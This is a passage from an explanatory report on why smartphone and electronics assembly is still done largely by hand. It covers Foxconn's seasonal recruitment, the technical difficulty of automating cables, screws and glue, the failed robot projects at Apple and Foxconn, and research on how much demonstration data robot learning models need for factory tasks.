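Volume flexibility depends more on how fast a factory can recruit workers than on how fast they learn. Foxconn employs about 100,000 people at Zhengzhou in the off-season, according to Caixin's *Extra Jobs and Higher Wages at Foxconn’s iPhone City for Latest Model* (2024). China Labor Watch estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 people worked there during the 2025 peak, and that the total approached 200,000 after little more than a month of hiring. These figures come from different years and sources, but they suggest that the plant can increase its workforce by at least half in a season, and perhaps double it.

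Labor agencies supply most of the extra people. More than half of the workforce came through agencies in 2025, although Chinese law limits the share to 10 percent. To attract workers, the agencies offer a bonus that rises and falls with demand. It rose from nothing in June 2025 to 4,800 yuan by early July and 9,800 yuan (about $1,380) in August, more than four times the monthly base wage. Workers had to stay for 90 days to collect it.

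The 2026 season followed the same pattern, with slightly lower pay. In August, as Foxconn prepared to make the iPhone 18 Pro and Apple's first folding phone, a recruiter at Zhengzhou quoted a bonus of 7,800 yuan for three months' work and a rate of 28 yuan (about $4.20) an hour for temporary workers, according to Global Times' *Foxconn launches urgent multi-city recruitment drive in China* (2026). A month earlier, the bonus was 6,000 yuan and the hourly rate was 26 yuan. Paying the August bonus to 50,000 seasonal workers would cost 390 million yuan, or about $58 million, on top of their ordinary pay.

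Factories rely little on layoffs when demand falls. Chinese law makes it difficult to dismiss employees, and Moon and colleagues found that dismissals were rare at the plant they studied. Agency contracts there typically lasted four to six months, and so many people quit that a factory could shrink its workforce just by hiring fewer replacements. This turnover lowers quality, but it also gives the factory a volume flexibility that robots lack.

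### The iPhone's glass screen

The New York Times article *Apple's Experience Shows Why Jobs Are Flowing to China* (Duhigg and Bradsher, 2012) gives a well-known example of a flexible workforce. Apple redesigned the first iPhone's screen only weeks before the phone went on sale in 2007. According to a former Apple executive, the new glass screens reached the Foxconn plant near midnight, a foreman woke 8,000 workers in the dormitories, and half an hour later they were fitting screens into frames. Within four days the plant was making more than 10,000 iPhones a day.

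Foxconn said this was impossible, because its timecard system kept people from working outside their approved shifts and workers got at least 12 hours' notice of any change. Foxconn employees disputed that in interviews with the newspaper. *How the iPhone was Made in China* (McGee, 2025) repeats the story but credits the Times, so the story still depends mainly on one unnamed executive.

Later reporting has revised the timeline more than it has revised the midnight scene. Duhigg and Bradsher wrote that Steve Jobs demanded glass a little over a month before the phone was due in stores. McGee dates the demand to late January, two weeks after Jobs presented the phone with a plastic screen. Jeff Williams, later Apple's chief operating officer, remembered Jobs complaining about scratches the day after the presentation, according to an account on MacSurfer. Wendell Weeks, the head of the glassmaker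 Corning, has said Jobs wanted mass production within six months (Fortune, 2025).

Apple and its suppliers used those months for engineering. They had to find companies that could cut the glass and coat it to sense touch, work out how to etch a sensor on both sides of a sheet, and build custom robots to bond the layers in a clean room. Balda, a German touchscreen supplier, said the switch to glass forced it to redesign parts of its production line from scratch and delayed the increase in iPhone output by two weeks, AppleInsider's *Briefly* reported that summer.

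The changeover to glass therefore took about five months, and the midnight shift was its last step. If the story is true, it is good evidence that thousands of people can start a new manual task within an hour, but it doesn't show that they were efficient. Ten thousand phones a day from 8,000 workers is about nine phones per worker per week. On the lines in the reliability study, the median was 115 devices per worker per week. The products were different, and some of the 8,000 may have had other work, but Foxconn seems to have made up for a slow start by using many workers.

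Customers returned about one in seven of the first iPhones within a year. McGee attributes this to problems with the home button and volume controls, and to people using the phone far more than anyone had expected, rather than to careless assembly.

A large workforce is also of little use when a component is not ready. In August 2014, less than three weeks before the expected launch of the iPhone 6, Reuters reported that an attempt to make its screen thinner had left suppliers scrambling, according to Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Reuters reports a last minute iPhone snafu. What else is new?*

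### What it costs to keep people flexible

This flexibility costs more than assembly workers' wages. Apple estimated that it needed about 8,700 industrial engineers to oversee 200,000 iPhone assembly workers, or one for every 23. Duhigg and Bradsher report that finding them took 15 days in China, and that Apple's analysts expected it to take up to nine months in the United States. Apple also sent its own engineers to train workers at Chinese factories and paid for specialized equipment there, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *How Apple's presence in China helped with the creation of the iPhone* (2025).

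Recruitment is also expensive, particularly where workers have other choices. Moon and colleagues quote the example of General Electric, which hired 6,500 people for an American appliance factory to end up with the 2,500 it needed to begin volume production, and then faced another 23 percent turnover that year. Even the Zhengzhou plant has trouble finding enough people, and in September 2025 it stopped requiring medical examinations so that it could hire faster. Workers at a factory without a large pool of migrant labor nearby may learn new products just as quickly, but the factory will have much less volume flexibility.

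Workers bear some of the burden of this flexibility. China Labor Watch found that most people at Zhengzhou worked 60 hours a week during the investigation, and some worked 75. New recruits paid 150 yuan a month to sleep six to a room in dormitories. One agency worker earned 25 yuan an hour but received only 12 yuan of it on the regular payday, and would have lost the rest by leaving early. The group says this may amount to forced labor. It campaigns against such practices, and its findings come from undercover work and 102 interviews, so they may not be typical of the whole plant. If the authorities enforced the limits on overtime and agency work, the same flexibility would cost Foxconn more, and robots would be relatively cheaper.

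Workers also need new equipment when the product changes. A former Apple engineer told McGee that Foxconn won much of its early business by paying for its customers' molds, dies and fixtures, which could cost half a million to a million dollars for one product. Someone has to write instructions for more than sixty types of station and adapt the test fixtures to the new phone. A person can hold a tablet case by hand to build a few prototypes, but not to build 200 an hour all day. Slow toolmaking therefore delays full production even if the workers can learn the job in two days.

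## Why are electronics still assembled largely by hand?

Machines build most of a phone's circuit board by placing components, melting solder and inspecting the joints. People then put the board, screen, battery and cameras into the case, thread the cables, stick down the battery, fit the waterproof seals and check the finished surface. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* estimates that a smartphone takes 70 to 80 handling steps, of which people do about 50 to 55.

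### What made circuit boards easy to automate

The plants that Suarez and colleagues studied in the early 1990s already had programmable machines for placing components on boards. These machines work well partly because the electronics industry standardized what they handle. Most components come in a limited range of package shapes, and suppliers pack the small ones in long tapes with one component in each evenly spaced pocket. The machine advances the tape by one pocket, lifts the component with a vacuum nozzle and sets it down on a dab of solder paste. It locates the board by marks printed on it. The surface is flat, the nozzle comes straight down, and nothing bends. When an oven melts the solder, surface tension pulls slightly crooked components into line.

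A new board needs a new program, but engineers can generate most of it from the design file. Technicians load different reels and fit a new stencil for the solder paste. The machine that built last year's tablet board can build next year's because both boards use the same kinds of component packages and tape.

Bulky components with pins are harder. *Meta-learning enhanced adaptive robot control strategy for automated PCB assembly* (2025) describes a robot that pushes the pins of a power transistor through holes in a board. The transistors vary slightly in shape, each sits a little differently in the gripper, the holes vary from board to board, and the tray may be slightly out of place. If each error were 0.1 mm, they could add up to 0.4 mm, though they would usually partly cancel. A robot that always goes to the programmed position will sometimes press the pins against solid board. The robot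 in the paper detects the resistance and searches nearby for the holes, much as a worker would.

Errors accumulate the same way in final assembly, and far fewer of the parts are standard. Designers reshape the case, battery and cables for each model, and each layer of parts hides the one below it.

Instruments take the measurements during testing, but on the phone lines that Moon and colleagues studied, workers put each phone into the test fixture. Robots can do this loading more easily than assembly because a finished phone is rigid. Apple replaced some workers with robots for testing the Apple TV, Apple Watch and iPad, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Attempts to Automate Product Assembly Have Met With Limited Success* (2020), and AgiBot's robots at Longcheer now do similar loading work. Packing is less suitable for robots because it involves soft film, folded paper and loose charging cables,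 and the contents of the box can differ by country.

### The hardest operations

Flexible cables are hard for robots to handle because they change shape when touched. *Memory-updated-based Framework for 100% Reliable Flexible Flat Cables Insertion* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot inserting a cable into a socket with a clearance of 0.5 mm. Ordinary camera alignment can leave an error of up to 1.5 mm, and nearby components often block the camera's view, so the robot relied on touch. It pushed the cable down while a sensor in its gripper measured force in three directions, because a misaligned cable also pushes sideways. A neural network then classified the cable's position as one of seven, from three steps too far left to three steps too far right, with 97.92 percent accuracy.

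To avoid acting on a wrong reading, the robot kept a probability for each position and updated it after every push with Bayes' rule:

P(position | reading) ∝ P(reading | position) × P(position)

Suppose a robot estimates an 80 percent chance that a cable is aligned. Its sensor reports success for 98 percent of aligned cables and 1 percent of misaligned ones. After one report of success, the estimate rises to about 99.7 percent. The robot's threshold is 99.9 percent, so it pushes the cable again to check.

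All 100 test insertions eventually succeeded, but a robot that failed on one cable in 100 would have about a 37 percent chance of passing the same test. The tests also left out picking up the cable and aligning it by camera. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), a robot used a six-step vision process to plug in a cable harness. It could reliably grasp a connector only if the connector hung within 5 cm of its socket, whereas a worker can pick up a cable that has fallen behind the board.

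The alternative is to build a machine around one type of cable. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) describes a device that spreads and aligns the metal terminals at the end of a ribbon cable, tilts and slides them into the mouth of a plastic housing, moves them side to side to work them further in, and clamps them until they are fully seated. A person does all of this with their fingers. A different housing would probably require at least some new mechanisms.

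The small connectors that join a phone's camera or screen to its main board need even more precise placement, typically to within ±0.2 mm in position and ±1.5 degrees in rotation (Shen, Wang and Wu, 2026, in *MCFR*). The robot in that study could reach a position specified in coordinates to within about 0.1 mm. That error is half the position tolerance, without counting any shift of the connector in the gripper. But the robot could return to a position it had already visited to within 0.03 mm. The researchers therefore guided it through one successful insertion and photographed the connector in its gripper. For each later connector, software compared a new photograph with that one and corrected the robot's final movement by the difference.

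The robot succeeded in 99.25 percent of insertions. At 200 phones an hour, that would still mean three failures every two hours for each connector on the phone. The study also found that networks trained for this job can learn the wrong cue. In the training photographs, the background shifted along with the connector, so a network could measure the background instead. In production, the background stays still while the connector slips in the gripper. The remedy was to mask out the background.

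Driving screws takes less precise vision but a better sense of force. The robot has to pick up the screw at the right angle, line it up with the hole and notice if the thread catches. MacRumors reported that the screws in Apple's products were so small that its robots could not measure the force they were applying, whereas a worker can feel when something is wrong. A robot that follows a fixed program will keep turning a crooked screw until it damages the thread. Force sensing has since improved, and NVIDIA says that wheeled humanoid robots in Foxconn's factories now use force control to fasten screws. But the robots also have to be very reliable, because a single product can have many screws. One MacBook keyboard had 88, so a robot that got 99.9 percent of screws right would still spoil about one keyboard in 12.

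Apple's tolerance for glue was often about a millimeter. Many industrial robots can position a nozzle far more accurately than that, so positioning alone probably doesn't explain why a former member of Apple's automation team thought well-trained Chinese workers did the job better. Glue spreads differently as its temperature changes. Adhesive film can stretch, trap air or stick to the gripper, and a robot usually cannot peel it off and try again. Batteries are also hard to handle because their soft pouches deform under pressure. The robot needs to see where the adhesive has gone and feel how hard it is pressing, so a program that repeats the same path isn't enough.

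Manufacturers and their customers often agree on which cosmetic marks are acceptable by comparing samples, rather than by setting a tolerance in millimeters. A fine scratch may show only when light strikes it at a certain angle, so workers tilt a phone as they inspect it. Fitting the back cover also takes both sight and touch, because too little pressure leaves a gap and too much can mark the finish. A speck of dust on a robot's gripper can scratch every phone the robot handles until someone notices.

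### One year to pay for a machine

A phone model stays in production for 12 to 18 months, and demand for assembly peaks around its launch. Engineers cannot finish the tooling until designers finish the parts, which leaves only months to build the machines, test them on prototypes and copy them for every line. A machine that arrives three months late misses that peak.

Suppose a factory spends $300,000 on a machine that plugs in one cable and replaces four workers, two on each of two shifts. If each worker works 3,000 hours a year at $4.20 an hour, the rate for temporary workers at Zhengzhou in August 2026, the machine saves about $50,000 a year and takes six years to pay for itself. If next year's phone has a different socket and the machine cannot adapt, the factory loses about $250,000.

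According to AppleInsider's *How Apple learned automation can't match human skill*, hand assembly also lets Apple move production to a different supplier when one has problems or cannot keep up. Apple would lose much of that freedom if every supplier needed its own automated line and had to update it each year.

### Foxconn's million robots

In 2011 Terry Gou, Foxconn's founder, predicted that the company would install a million robots in its Chinese factories within three years. The next year, Apple executives including Tim Cook visited an experimental line where robots cut, polished and partly assembled iPads.

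Foxconn's first "Foxbots" were accurate only to 0.05 mm, while Apple's products required 0.02 mm, according to MacRumors' *Foxconn Robots Proving Unsuitable for iPhone Assembly, Updated Versions in the Works* (2014), which relied on a Chinese business website. Fortune (2016) reported that Foxconn had deployed about 40,000 of its own robots by the end of 2016 and still aimed to automate iPhone production fully. In 2019 it had about 100,000 robots, a tenth of Gou's target for 2014.

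Foxconn automated more than its robot count suggests, because it had also installed hundreds of thousands of other automated machines. It still employed a million people when He Huifeng reported in *Foxconn hits bumps in road to full automation* that it was slowing its automation program. Foxconn said people were cheaper and adapted more easily to ever-shorter product lives. Dai Chia-peng, who ran its automation committee, called highly automated manufacturing "still an ideal."

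### Apple's two attempts

Apple set up a robotics lab in Sunnyvale, California, in 2012 to halve the labor on a production line, a cut of about 15,000 workers. It closed the lab in 2018 after trouble with glue and screws, though other parts of the company reportedly continued some of the work.

Apple's 2014 attempt to automate assembly of the 12-inch MacBook at a Chinese factory was an expensive failure. The work included fitting the screen, keyboard and trackpad into the case. Conveyors moved erratically, containers piled up on them, and the robot that fastened the 88 keyboard screws kept malfunctioning, so people had to redo most of its work. Apple delayed the launch by about six months. David Bourne, a roboticist who had worked with Foxconn, said that automation is amazing when it works, but "when something breaks, God knows what happens." A worker notices a dropped screw at once, but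 the line could carry on without detecting the fault.

Apple tried again to automate assembly after workers clashed with police at the Zhengzhou plant in November 2022. Sabih Khan, its head of operations, told managers to cut workers on iPhone final assembly lines by as much as 50 percent over the next few years, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple wants to replace 50% of iPhone final assembly line workers* (2024). Apple revived projects it had postponed because of their high short-term cost, AppleInsider reported. The machinery can cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to PhoneArena's *Apple reportedly plans to replace 50% of iPhone assembly line workers*.

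This time Apple tried to automate individual operations instead of a whole product. According to AppleMagazine, machines began installing metal brackets and flexible circuit boards, which reduced the need for thousands of workers, but Apple stopped a plan to automate button installation on the iPhone 16 because too many units were defective. The success with flexible circuit boards is more surprising than the success with brackets, and it suggests that dedicated machines can handle some bendable parts when the volume is large enough.

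Nearly everything public about these two attempts comes from two investigations by The Information, a technology news site, so the other outlets do not independently confirm it. Some independent confirmation comes from Zhengzhou, where Foxconn was still recruiting urgently for the iPhone 18 Pro in August 2026, which would be surprising if Apple were close to halving its assembly workforce.

### Robots for AI servers

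Foxconn has returned to its goal of a million robots, citing rising wages and the trend toward producing closer to customers (Tu and Chen, *Million-unit AI robot army no longer a dream*). In November 2025 it formed a joint venture with Intrinsic, which described the project as "not a pilot" but would not disclose the investment (Fortune, 2025). Foxconn and Nvidia also planned to use humanoid robots at a Houston plant that makes AI servers. Tom's Hardware reported that they were aiming for early 2026 and that Foxconn had trained robots to move objects, insert cables and do assembly work.

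AI servers differ from phones in ways that matter for automation. Each server rack is worth far more than a phone, and factories make far fewer racks than phones. A rack holds more than 30 trays with hundreds of connectors, and people do much of the assembly, according to Instrumental, which sells software to electronics manufacturers.

In October 2026 Nvidia and Foxconn (formally Hon Hai) announced that robots had improved the success rates of critical steps in assembling Nvidia's GB300 servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026). The robots worked on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its systems before delivery. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026), a Russian summary of Nvidia's account, gives results and targets for two tasks.

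| Task | Success rate | Target rate | Time | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a power bar and fasten it at 16 points | Over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plug in four cables | 90–95% | Not given | About 160 seconds (40 per cable) | 72 seconds |

If the second task's success rate is per cable, the robots would plug in all four cables without a failure on only 66 to 81 percent of trays. Nvidia says the technology is not ready for wide use, partly because the two arms do not yet coordinate well enough. It chose adaptable robots because the trays change quickly and the volumes are fairly small, so a fixed line would not be worth building.

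Product designers can also remove a difficult operation. Nvidia designed the compute trays of its next server platform without cables, according to SemiAnalysis. Assembling those trays will not require a worker or a robot to plug in cables, which leaves one less use for robots that have learned to do it.

Foxconn's enthusiasm for humanoids seems to have cooled a little. *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype* (Liao, 2026) reports that the company emphasized industrial and medical robots instead at its annual technology event in November 2026. Foxconn is also using AI to help its human workers. NVIDIA says that software that watches workers and checks that they follow the procedure has led to a 3 percent increase in the share of Foxconn's products that pass inspection the first time. Apple has bought Drishti, a company whose software analyzes video of assembly lines. Robots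 therefore have to compete with workers who are also getting better tools.

### The small-batch manufacturer's problem

A phone maker can afford dedicated machines but cannot keep using them for long. A line that makes 200 phones an hour for 6,000 hours a year produces 1.2 million, so the $300,000 cable machine adds only 25 cents to the cost of each phone even if it is used for just one year. For a contract manufacturer that makes 2,000 industrial controllers a year, the same machine would add $15 to each unit, a high cost for plugging in one cable, even if it stayed useful for ten years.

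Contract manufacturers therefore automate operations that many of their products share. Owczarek, whose company Fideltronik builds cells of this kind, told Evertiq that a manufacturer can automate perhaps 70 to 80 percent of production and that people do the rest better. This figure is not comparable with the much lower estimate for phones, because a contract manufacturer may sell mostly finished circuit boards and because the phone estimate is based on a count of handling steps.

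A robot that learned new products cheaply would help both the phone maker and the contract manufacturer. The phone maker could keep the robot when the phone model changed, but would need it to match the speed and reliability of a large line. The contract manufacturer could use it for dozens of products and might accept a slower robot if each changeover was cheap enough to repeat every few days.

### Are low wages the real reason?

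Low wages are part of the reason. If the four workers earned $25 an hour instead of $4.20, the cable machine would save $300,000 a year and pay for itself in one year, roughly the life of one phone model. A machine is worth buying when its annual saving times its useful life in years exceeds its cost. Cheap labor reduces the saving and frequent redesigns shorten the useful life, so each makes the other a bigger obstacle to automation.

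Low wages do not fully explain why electronics are still assembled largely by hand. Rising wages gave Fideltronik a strong reason to automate, but each of its early robots needed two engineers and replaced only one or two operators. Low-wage factories also use machines to build circuit boards, though this is weaker evidence because placing thousands of tiny components by hand would be too slow to compete. Apple's second attempt at automation also had motives besides pay, including difficulty recruiting enough workers, according to heise online's *Apple wants to automate iPhone production*.

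Assembly wages are also small compared with the cost of mistakes. Sixty stations at 20 to 30 seconds each amount to 20 to 30 minutes of work, or about $1.40 to $2.10 per phone at $4.20 an hour. Automating half of that work would save roughly a dollar per phone at most. If a phone costs $400 to build, ruining one extra phone in every 400 would cancel the saving. At $25 an hour, the same automation would save about $4 to $6 per phone, and the factory would have to ruin at least four extra phones in every 400 to cancel it.

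## How many demonstrations does a robot need for a new task?

In most published results, robots learned a new task from about 50 to several hundred demonstrations, or ten minutes to 20 hours of recordings. Physical Intelligence (2025), the company that developed the VLA π0, found that one to 20 hours of data was enough to fine-tune the model for a variety of tasks, but warned that other users' results might differ. The number of demonstrations needed depends mainly on how precise the task is, what the model has already learned and what success rate the factory needs. Teaching a task also takes much longer than the recordings last, because people have to reset the parts between demonstrations and then train and test the model.

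### From a demonstration to a working robot

A developer pretrains the model long before a factory uses it. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0's developers used about 10,000 hours of recordings of people steering robots, while NVIDIA used 20,000 hours of first-person human video for one of its GR00T models. The factory or its supplier then adapts the model to a particular task.

An operator teleoperates the robot through the task, using a handheld controller or a pair of "leader" arms whose movements the robot copies. A computer stores the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the operator's command, typically 20 to 50 times a second. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) records the leader arm's position as the command, because the gap between the leader arm and the robot's arm determines how hard the robot pushes. When a plug reaches the bottom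 of its socket, for example, the robot's gripper stops, but the operator can keep pushing the leader arm forward to make the robot press harder.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it produces roughly the operator's commands when it receives the same images. Engineers can adjust all the weights, or freeze them and train a small added set. The best-known way to do the latter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

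W′ = W + B · A

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 66,000, or 1.6 percent as many. Training only B and A takes much less memory than training W, but the model may not be able to change enough to learn the task.

The choice of which weights to train can matter as much as the number of demonstrations. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared four models on one pick-and-place task, and changing which weights were trained raised the largest model's success rate from 4 to 65 percent. Two of the four models often failed to start moving. Cutting the idle moments from the beginning of each demonstration fixed the problem in one of them, which had presumably learned to stay still from those moments.

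Most current models predict movements in short sequences called action chunks. A robot that receives 50 commands a second needs 500 for a ten-second task. If the model predicts them one by one, a small error can put the arm somewhere that no demonstration covered, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. With chunks of 20 commands, the model makes 25 predictions instead of 500, so errors have fewer chances to build up. However, the robot reacts more slowly if something moves in the middle of a chunk. Many systems therefore predict a long chunk, carry out only the first part and then predict again.

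Finally, engineers have to test the model on a real robot, because its errors on recorded data poorly predict how well it will work. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026) trained many networks to plug in car connectors and found that the ones that best predicted the recorded movements were often not the ones that inserted the most plugs. They suggest this is because prediction error is averaged over the whole task, while failures come from rare moments, such as when a plug jams.

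### Learning from pictures or from video

A VLA starts from a model trained on images and text. In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) argue that such data teaches a model what objects are but not how they move or bend when touched. The VLA has to learn this from robot demonstrations, which are scarce and expensive.

Pai and colleagues propose an alternative, the video-action model, which builds on a model that can already predict how a video will continue. A smaller network, the action decoder, converts the video model's internal forecast into robot movements. When they gave the decoder information from the real future video instead of a forecast, the robot succeeded almost every time. Most of its failures therefore came from poor forecasts, so a better video model should make a better robot. They report that their model needed about a tenth as much robot data as a comparable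 VLA on simulated tasks, which is only moderate evidence about factories.

Generating a whole video before each movement would be far too slow, so the decoder uses the video model's internal calculations after as little as one denoising step, when the picture would still be mostly noise.

Both kinds of model often produce movements with flow matching, which avoids averaging different demonstrations together. If half the demonstrations pass a ribbon cable to the left of a post and half pass it to the right, a model that learned the average movement would steer the cable into the post. Kernbach and colleagues saw what may have been a similar failure with networks that received only the current image and force reading. The robot touched the socket and then stopped, possibly because the movements in a back-and-forth search average to zero. Giving the networks the ten most recent readings largely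 solved the problem.

Flow matching trains the model to turn random noise into one plausible movement. Let x be a recorded action chunk, ε a random chunk of the same length, and t a number between 0 and 1. The computer mixes the two:

x(t) = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from the recorded movement to pure noise at a constant rate, ε − x. The model receives the mixture, the value of t and the camera images, and learns to predict that rate:

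loss = average of (predicted rate − (ε − x))²

In production, the model starts from pure noise and works backward to t = 0, subtracting the predicted rate in small steps. If the correct movement is 2 mm and the random starting value is 6 mm, the rate is 4, so the steps subtract 4 mm in total and leave 2 mm. At the post, some starting values lead to a movement past it on the left, others to a movement past it on the right, and few to a collision.

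### The BMW experiment

*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a robot's success in factory work depends on the number of demonstrations. The researchers work at BMW and at mimic robotics, a Swiss company that also developed the model in the previous study. Their new model, FLUX-mimic, builds on FLUX 3, a video model from the German company Black Forest Labs.

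The researchers first looked at about 40 manual jobs in car manufacturing, then recorded 31 tasks for a total of 295.8 hours. Operators steering robots produced 218.9 of those hours. The other 76.8 hours are video from people who did the work themselves with cameras on their wrists and torso. That video contains no robot commands, so the researchers used it only to pretrain the video model.

The researchers tested four tasks on a pair of Franka arms with dexterous hands, and also tested two of them on a pair of cheaper Trossen arms with two-finger grippers. In control unit assembly, the robot mounts an electronic unit on an aluminum bracket. In fixture insertion, it pushes a unit into a rigid holder with little clearance. In soft-part kitting, it picks foam covers out of a bin and places them in a row of slots with the yellow side down. In wire harness routing, it runs a cable along a door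 panel and presses it into three clips.

To find out how much data the model needs, the researchers trained it on different amounts of kitting data and ran 40 trials with each version. They did the same with π0.5, the successor to π0, and with a simpler model trained only for this task. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the last stage. The table leaves out the results for four and 16 hours of data.

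| Hours of demonstrations | FLUX-mimic | π0.5 | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 77.5% | – | – |
| 8 | 95% | – | – |
| 32 | 92.5% | 82.5% | 70% |

The second hour of demonstrations raised FLUX-mimic's success rate by 32.5 percentage points, whereas the next six hours together added 17.5. Another 24 hours added nothing measurable, so a factory that needs 99 percent probably can't reach it just by recording more of the same demonstrations. The margin of error is also wide with only 40 trials. The robot's 31 successes after two hours are compatible with a true rate of about 62 to 88 percent, and its 38 successes after eight hours with 83 to 99 percent.

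The researchers also compared the three models on all four tasks, testing each model 20 times per task, or 18 times for the wire harness. This time, FLUX-mimic and π0.5 each learned all of a robot's tasks together.

| Task and robot | FLUX-mimic | π0.5 | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit assembly, Franka | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| Fixture insertion, Franka | 85% | 30% | 35% |
| Soft-part kitting, Franka | 100% | 75% | 70% |
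| Wire harness routing, Franka | 61% | 6% | 56% |
| Control unit assembly, Trossen | 50% | 60% | – |
| Fixture insertion, Trossen | 70% | 60% | – |

FLUX-mimic won easily on the Franka arms, but the two pretrained models tied on the Trossen arms, averaging 60 percent each. Chisari and colleagues suggest that π0.5 did better on the Trossen arms because it had learned mostly from robots with similar grippers. On the Franka arms, it could pick up the control unit but never inserted it precisely enough. π0.5's published pretraining data also includes no industrial tasks. These results are therefore weaker evidence about video-action models in general than the first four rows suggest.

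Of the four tasks, the wire harness matters most for electronics because it is the only one that involves a cable. FLUX-mimic succeeded in 11 of 18 trials, one more success than the simpler model, so its video pretraining gave it almost no measurable advantage. This result doesn't support the idea that video teaches a model how flexible things move, although 18 trials are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

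Another test supports the idea more strongly. FLUX-mimic normally keeps learning to predict video while it learns the robot's movements:

total loss = action loss + video loss

The researchers trained a second version without the video loss, starting from the same pretrained model and using the same data. On the kitting task, the version with the video loss succeeded in 20 of 20 trials and the version without it in 13 of 20. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time if the two versions were equally good. But this result comes from only one task, the one where FLUX-mimic did best.

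The main limitation of the study is that the researchers pretrained FLUX-mimic's video model on all of their industrial recordings, including those of the four test tasks. The version that learned kitting from one hour of demonstrations had therefore already been trained on video of the other 31 hours, without the robot commands. The results show how few commands the model needs once it has plenty of video of the job. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) calls it an open question what the model would need for a job that was not in its training video. To answer it, the researchers would have to leave a task out of pretraining entirely.

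A product change often creates that kind of job, although a new variant may look much like the old one. A factory might close some of the gap by filming its workers as they build the first units by hand, which needs no robot. The model's owner would then have to continue pretraining on the new video, and the study does not report how long that would take or how much of the benefit it would preserve.

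### One hour of data for GEN-1

In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1 and said the model had reached 99 percent success on several tasks with about one hour of robot data for each. The company had pretrained GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of data, mostly from devices that people wore while they worked. None of the pretraining data came from robots, so the model learned both the task and how to control the robot from the same hour of robot data.

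| Task | Run without human help | GEN-1 | GEN-0, the previous model | GEN-0 without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | Over 200 times | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 200 times | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 100 times | 99% | 62% | 42% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 times | – | – | – |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 times | – | – | – |
| Kitting auto parts | Over an hour | – | – | – |

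The last two columns are good evidence that pretraining matters, since Generalist says the comparisons are like for like. GEN-1 was also fast, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and putting a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds.

The success rates are harder to interpret because Generalist does not say how many trials they come from. A robot with a true success rate of 99 percent would complete 200 boxes in a row only about 13 percent of the time. Generalist may have shown its best run, or the robot may be more reliable than 99 percent at that task. The robot could also have failed during a run "without intervention" and carried on.

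Generalist chose which tasks to show, and acknowledges that others it tried did not reach 99 percent, but does not name them. GEN-1 improved through practice, and Generalist does not say in the announcement whether the one hour includes that practice, or how long setup, training and testing took. None of the six tasks involves plugging in a cable or fastening a screw. At 200 tablets an hour, a 99 percent success rate would still mean two failures an hour.

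Generalist has since tried to use even less data. According to IoT Tech News, its next model, GEN-1.5, averaged 59 percent on ten tasks with a single example of each.

### Why some tasks need more demonstrations

The precision a task requires makes a large difference. In the 2023 study that used leader arms, 50 demonstrations were enough for a robot to put a battery into a remote control in 96 percent of trials. With 100 demonstrations, it threaded a cable tie through a 3 mm loop in only 20 percent. In *FurnitureVLA* (2026), robots assembled furniture with magnetic joints that snapped together from about a centimeter away. Their success rate averaged 80 percent, but fell to 65 percent when the researchers halved the tolerance and to 18 percent when they cut it to a quarter of the original. The small connectors in a phone allow an error of about 0.2 mm.

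More demonstrations still help in assembly, but often slowly. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) tested another model that learns from video. On four tasks, including fitting gears and batteries, the model succeeded in 40 percent of trials after 50 demonstrations per task and about 68 percent after 200.

The same demonstrations can also produce very different results in different models. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zetta-RSR*, fine-tuned π0.5 and one of NVIDIA's GR00T models on five household and office tasks, such as putting a pen in a holder. With 120 demonstrations per task, π0.5 had an average success rate of 68 percent and the GR00T model 24 percent. With 60 demonstrations per task, π0.5 averaged 33 percent. Its 68 percent fell to 47 when the objects were in new positions or the lighting or background changed. A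 factory can control its lighting and use fixtures to hold parts in place, so its robots may need fewer demonstrations than home robots, though it has to pay for the fixtures.

Pretraining helps most when there are few demonstrations. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, a pretrained model did far better than a small model without pretraining when given a few dozen demonstrations, but the small model did at least as well with 100 or more. *ScaleVLA* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation. With only five demonstrations per task, a pretrained model with 552 billion weights succeeded in 77 percent of trials on one set of tasks, compared with 39 percent for one with 2 billion. The gap generally narrowed as the researchers added demonstrations.

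A factory that rarely changes products may not need a foundation model. Kernbach and colleagues trained a network with only about 15 million weights on 300 demonstrations of one car connector, and it succeeded in all 90 test insertions. The average success rate over five connectors was 93 percent. The test covered only part of the job, because the robot was already holding the plug and did not have to lock it in place. Each connector also needed its own 300 demonstrations, which is acceptable for a connector that stays in production for years. A contract manufacturer with hundreds of connectors would gain much more from a model that needed only ten demonstrations for each.

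### How long it takes to collect two hours of data

Two hours of data means two hours of robot movement, but collecting it takes longer. Between demonstrations, someone has to put the foam covers back in the bin or unplug the cable, and operators make mistakes and take breaks. Three of the studies give enough detail to compare the length of the recordings with the work needed to produce them.

| Study | Length of recordings | Time to collect them | Ratio |
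|---|---|---|---|
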